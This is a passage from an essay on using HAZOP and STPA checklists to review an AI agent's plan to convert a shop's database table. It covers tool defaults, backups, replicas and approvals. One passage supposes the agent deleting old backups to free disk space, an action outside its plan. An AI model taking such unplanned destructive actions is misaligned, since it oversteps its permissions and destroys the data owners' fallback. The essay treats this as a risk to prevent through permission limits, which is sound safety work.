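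With Percona's tool, the second of these errors can happen even if the agent issues its commands in the right order. By default, the tool deletes the original table after it copies the rows and swaps the tables. An agent that ran it with the default settings would carry out step 7 during step 4, before the check and two weeks early. A reviewer who applies the guide word "as well as" to step 4 asks what else happens when the agent converts the table, which leads almost directly to the manual's description of this default.

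The four types find the same event at step 7, as "deletes the old table before checking the new one", but they don't indicate that the cause is in step 4. The last step of a full STPA would look for causes, but a reviewer using only the four types might conclude that the agent's commands are in the right order and move on.

The deletion may also be hard to detect afterwards. The shop's orders table refers to its customers table, and the tool won't convert a table that others refer to unless the user chooses a method for updating those references. If the user lets the tool choose, it may use a method that deletes the original table *before* putting the new one in its place. Percona warns that if the second step fails, the original is already permanently lost. In *LP #1593184*, Schlesinger reported a run in which the tool used this method but printed a message that it was not deleting the old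 table. He called the problem cosmetic, which is fair for a person who has read the manual, but an agent could rely on that message when deciding whether it still has a fallback.

"Other than" is most useful at step 2, where the agent could restore the backup to the wrong place. PostgreSQL's restore program has an option that recreates the database named in the backup file and puts the data there. With this option, the program uses the database named in the command only to issue its opening instructions. If the test copy is on the same server as the live database, an agent that specified "test" could write to the live database while trying to check its backup. The four types include this error under "provided", but have no separate prompt about what the agent is acting on.

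Applying the guide word "missing" reveals that the plan doesn't say what the agent should do if the check at step 5 fails. Writes are off at that point, so the agent would have to improvise with a few minutes left before the outage became a loss. The plan needs a step that puts the old table back. An STPA analyst would find this gap under "not provided" only after adding "put the old table back" to the agent's possible actions.

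Restoring the old table becomes harder after step 6, because customers are changing the new table and the old one is going out of date. Percona's tool can keep copying new changes to the old table, but the user has to choose that option before the conversion begins. "Missing" might lead a reviewer to ask about this as well, but only if the reviewer considers a fault that appears after the shop has reopened.

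### What goes wrong when the agent follows the plan

The nightly job deletes the backup from step 1 after seven days. A week later the agent deletes the old table, as planned. The new table may have passed its check, but if someone finds a fault in the third week, the shop has no copy of the original data.

Neither deletion is a mistake by itself. The job removes an old backup, as it does every night, and the agent keeps the old table for two weeks as a precaution. Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that act on the same thing without interacting, because each may rely on assumptions about what the other will do.

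STPA leads a reviewer to this problem by requiring them to ask in what context deleting the old table would be unsafe. One answer is when no usable backup from before the change remains, and the nightly job on the diagram shows how that could happen. The same question produces several other entries.

| Controller | Type | Entry | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Provided | Deletes the old table when the backup from step 1 no longer exists | Lost fallback |
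| Agent | Provided | Converts the table when several customers have the same blank membership number | Faulty table |
| Agent | Provided | Stops writes when the shop's second database server is running behind | Long stop |
| Approver | Wrong timing | Approves the deletion two weeks ahead, before anyone can know which copies will remain | Lost fallback |
| Nightly job | Not provided | Doesn't delete old backups when the conversion needs the disk space | Long stop |

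The second entry comes from Percona's warning about changes that forbid duplicate values. If two records have the same value, the tool copies one and silently drops the other. Suppose the shop stores a blank for every customer who has no membership number. All but one of those customers would be missing from the new table, even though the agent had converted it as instructed. By default the tool blocks this kind of change and gives the user a query for finding duplicates, but the agent could turn that protection off.

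Percona adds that a customer could create a duplicate after the query has run, so the agent should run the query after step 3, when nobody can write to the table. This is also a good reason to keep step 3. For many other changes, the plan could leave writes on and remove the risk of a long stop, because the tool is designed to let customers keep using a table during the conversion.

The third entry concerns a replica, a second server that keeps a running copy of the database. Percona's tool pauses its copying whenever a replica is more than a second behind and waits indefinitely for it to catch up. If the agent has already stopped writes, the shop can't take orders during the wait. HAZOP's "less" would also lead a reviewer to consider a slow conversion, but the STPA entry points to a simple remedy, checking the replica before stopping writes.

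The replica can't serve as the missing fallback, as Percona's bug report *LP #1597497* shows. A user found that neither the old nor the new version of a table remained after a conversion. The table was missing from the replica too, because the database had passed on the command to delete it. The user had to rebuild the table from the database's log of changes.

### Would a good HAZOP team have found the same problems?

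A good team could find the expired backup by examining safeguards. The team would apply "out of sequence" to step 7 and ask what happens if the agent deletes the old table too early. The consequence is that the shop can't recover from a faulty conversion, and the safeguard is the backup from step 1. Someone might then ask how long the shop keeps its backups, and anyone who knew about the seven-day rule would see the problem.

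The team could also find the backup problem with "as well as", which Bridges and Clark define to include things that happen in addition to a correctly performed step. Writing down the conditions before step 1 doesn't reveal the problem, because it doesn't exist yet. But the plan has a two-week gap before step 7, and a team that wrote down the conditions again at that point would have to list the copies that still existed.

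So the HAZOP team's route depends on what its members know. The equivalent of an experienced operator here would be the person who looks after the shop's databases. A member of staff who reads the plan alone, or a language model that has only the text, may not know that the nightly job exists. STPA has the same difficulty. The job was on the diagram because the example's author put it there, and an analyst who had never heard of it could have written a good entry about a missing backup without seeing why the backup would disappear.

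The entries about duplicates and the approver are harder to find with HAZOP. The agent converts the table as the step says, so a team has no deviation to discuss unless somebody states the intention more broadly, as "every customer is in the new table". The approval isn't one of the seven steps. A HAZOP team could add it to the procedure and apply the guide words to it, but the guide words include no prompt to do so.

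Including the approver is useful because reviewers can then check whether an approval would come too late or too early. The shop shouldn't require an approval between steps 3 and 6, since customers would be unable to order while the agent waited for an answer. An approval for step 7 could come too early, so that step needs its own approval on the day.

### What neither list finds

The test copy in step 2 contains the details of every customer. If it is on a server that all the shop's developers can use, people who shouldn't see those details could read them. Neither list prompts for this, because the losses cover only lost data and outages. An analyst who thought of the test server could add a hazard about private data, but the four types wouldn't bring it to mind.

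The agent might also do something that isn't in the plan. Copying a table takes disk space, and if the disk fills during step 4, the agent might delete old backups to make room. "As well as" is the closest prompt, since its definition covers an extra action taken as a short cut, but a reviewer could answer it in many other ways without thinking of the backups. With the four types, the reviewer would ask about the nightly job deleting backups, and would ask about the agent deleting them only if the diagram showed that it could.

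For this kind of problem, a list of what the agent has permission to do is more useful than either checklist. If the agent's account can't delete backups, the reviewer doesn't have to guess whether it will. A reviewer who finds that it can delete them should add deletion to the agent's control actions and apply the four unsafe control action types to it.

### The effort of using both

The long HAZOP set would take about an hour for these seven steps at the pace of the Phillips review, and the two-word form would take less than 50 minutes. Few people would spend that long reviewing an agent's plan to change one table.

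No comparable figure exists for applying the four types to a plan, and STPA requires the shop to identify hazards and draw a diagram first. But the shop would have to draw the diagram only once. The approver, the nightly job and the replica would be the same for the next database change, so later reviews would take less time if someone kept the diagram up to date.

Applying the long HAZOP set and then the four types would mean

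47 + 25 + 6 = 78 questions.

Many of the questions in the two checklists are the same in different words, such as "skip" and "not provided" at all seven steps. If a reviewer has already used the two-word form of HAZOP, the four unsafe control action types mainly add the question of when a step would do harm if the agent followed it exactly. If a reviewer has already used the four types, the most useful additions from HAZOP are "missing", "as well as" and "other than".

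### A review order without the repeats

The example suggests starting the review with the actions the agent can't undo. Each is safe only under certain conditions, and most of the earlier steps exist to meet them. For instance, deleting the old table is safe only if the new table exists and is complete, and the shop has a usable backup that will last. A reviewer who writes down these conditions has already asked what happens if the agent skips the backup, the restore, the conversion or the check.

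1. List the losses and hazards, and every person or program that can act on the same data. Check what the agent has permission to do.
2. Starting with the actions that the agent can't undo, ask under what conditions each step would lead to a hazard even if the agent carried it out as written (7 questions).
3. Ask what happens if the agent skips a step that the previous answers haven't covered, here steps 3, 6 and 7 (3 questions).
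4. Ask whether each step could come too early or too late, stop partway or go on too long (7 questions).
5. Ask whether each step could affect the wrong thing or have an extra effect, and look up the tool's default settings (7 questions).
6. Ask once which steps are missing, including what the agent should do when a check fails (1 question).
7. Ask when it would be unsafe for each of the other controllers to act, not to act, or to act at the wrong time (6 questions).
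8. For each serious entry, ask how the agent would know about the problem and whether each safeguard will still exist at that moment.

The numbered questions total 31, compared with 78 for the two lists separately. A reviewer with only ten minutes could answer the first two items and look up the default settings for steps 4 and 7, which would be enough to find the expired backup and the tool that deletes the old table during the conversion.

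The saving is smaller than it looks because some of the combined questions contain several others. The fourth item asks about four kinds of error at once, so a reviewer may think of one and move on. The two-word form has the same weakness. It would be sensible to ask each part separately for steps that the agent can't undo. A program that reviews plans can easily do this for every step, though it will probably raise more false alarms. Nobody has tested this order on real plans, and it may suit this example too well because the example helped to produce it.

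Using it, the reviewer would send the plan back with these changes:

- keep the old table for a month instead of two weeks;
- rehearse the conversion before stopping writes, using the tool's option to copy everything and then discard the new table, to see how long it takes;
- check that the replica is up to date before stopping writes, and run the query for duplicates afterwards;
- set the options that keep the old table and let an interrupted conversion resume;
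- compare the number of customers in the two tables, and put the old table back if the check fails;
- ask for a second approval before deleting the old table, with a list of the copies that exist on that day.

The second approval adds an interruption, and Doshi and colleagues warn that people get used to frequent requests for confirmation. But one request to confirm an irreversible deletion seems justified, especially since the list of copies gives the approver something specific to check.

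The revised plan also needs its own review because some of the changes affect each other. For example, the option that keeps the old table has no effect if the tool uses the method that deletes the original before the swap. To keep the old table, the agent would have to update the references from the orders table another way, which might take longer than the 20 minutes available.
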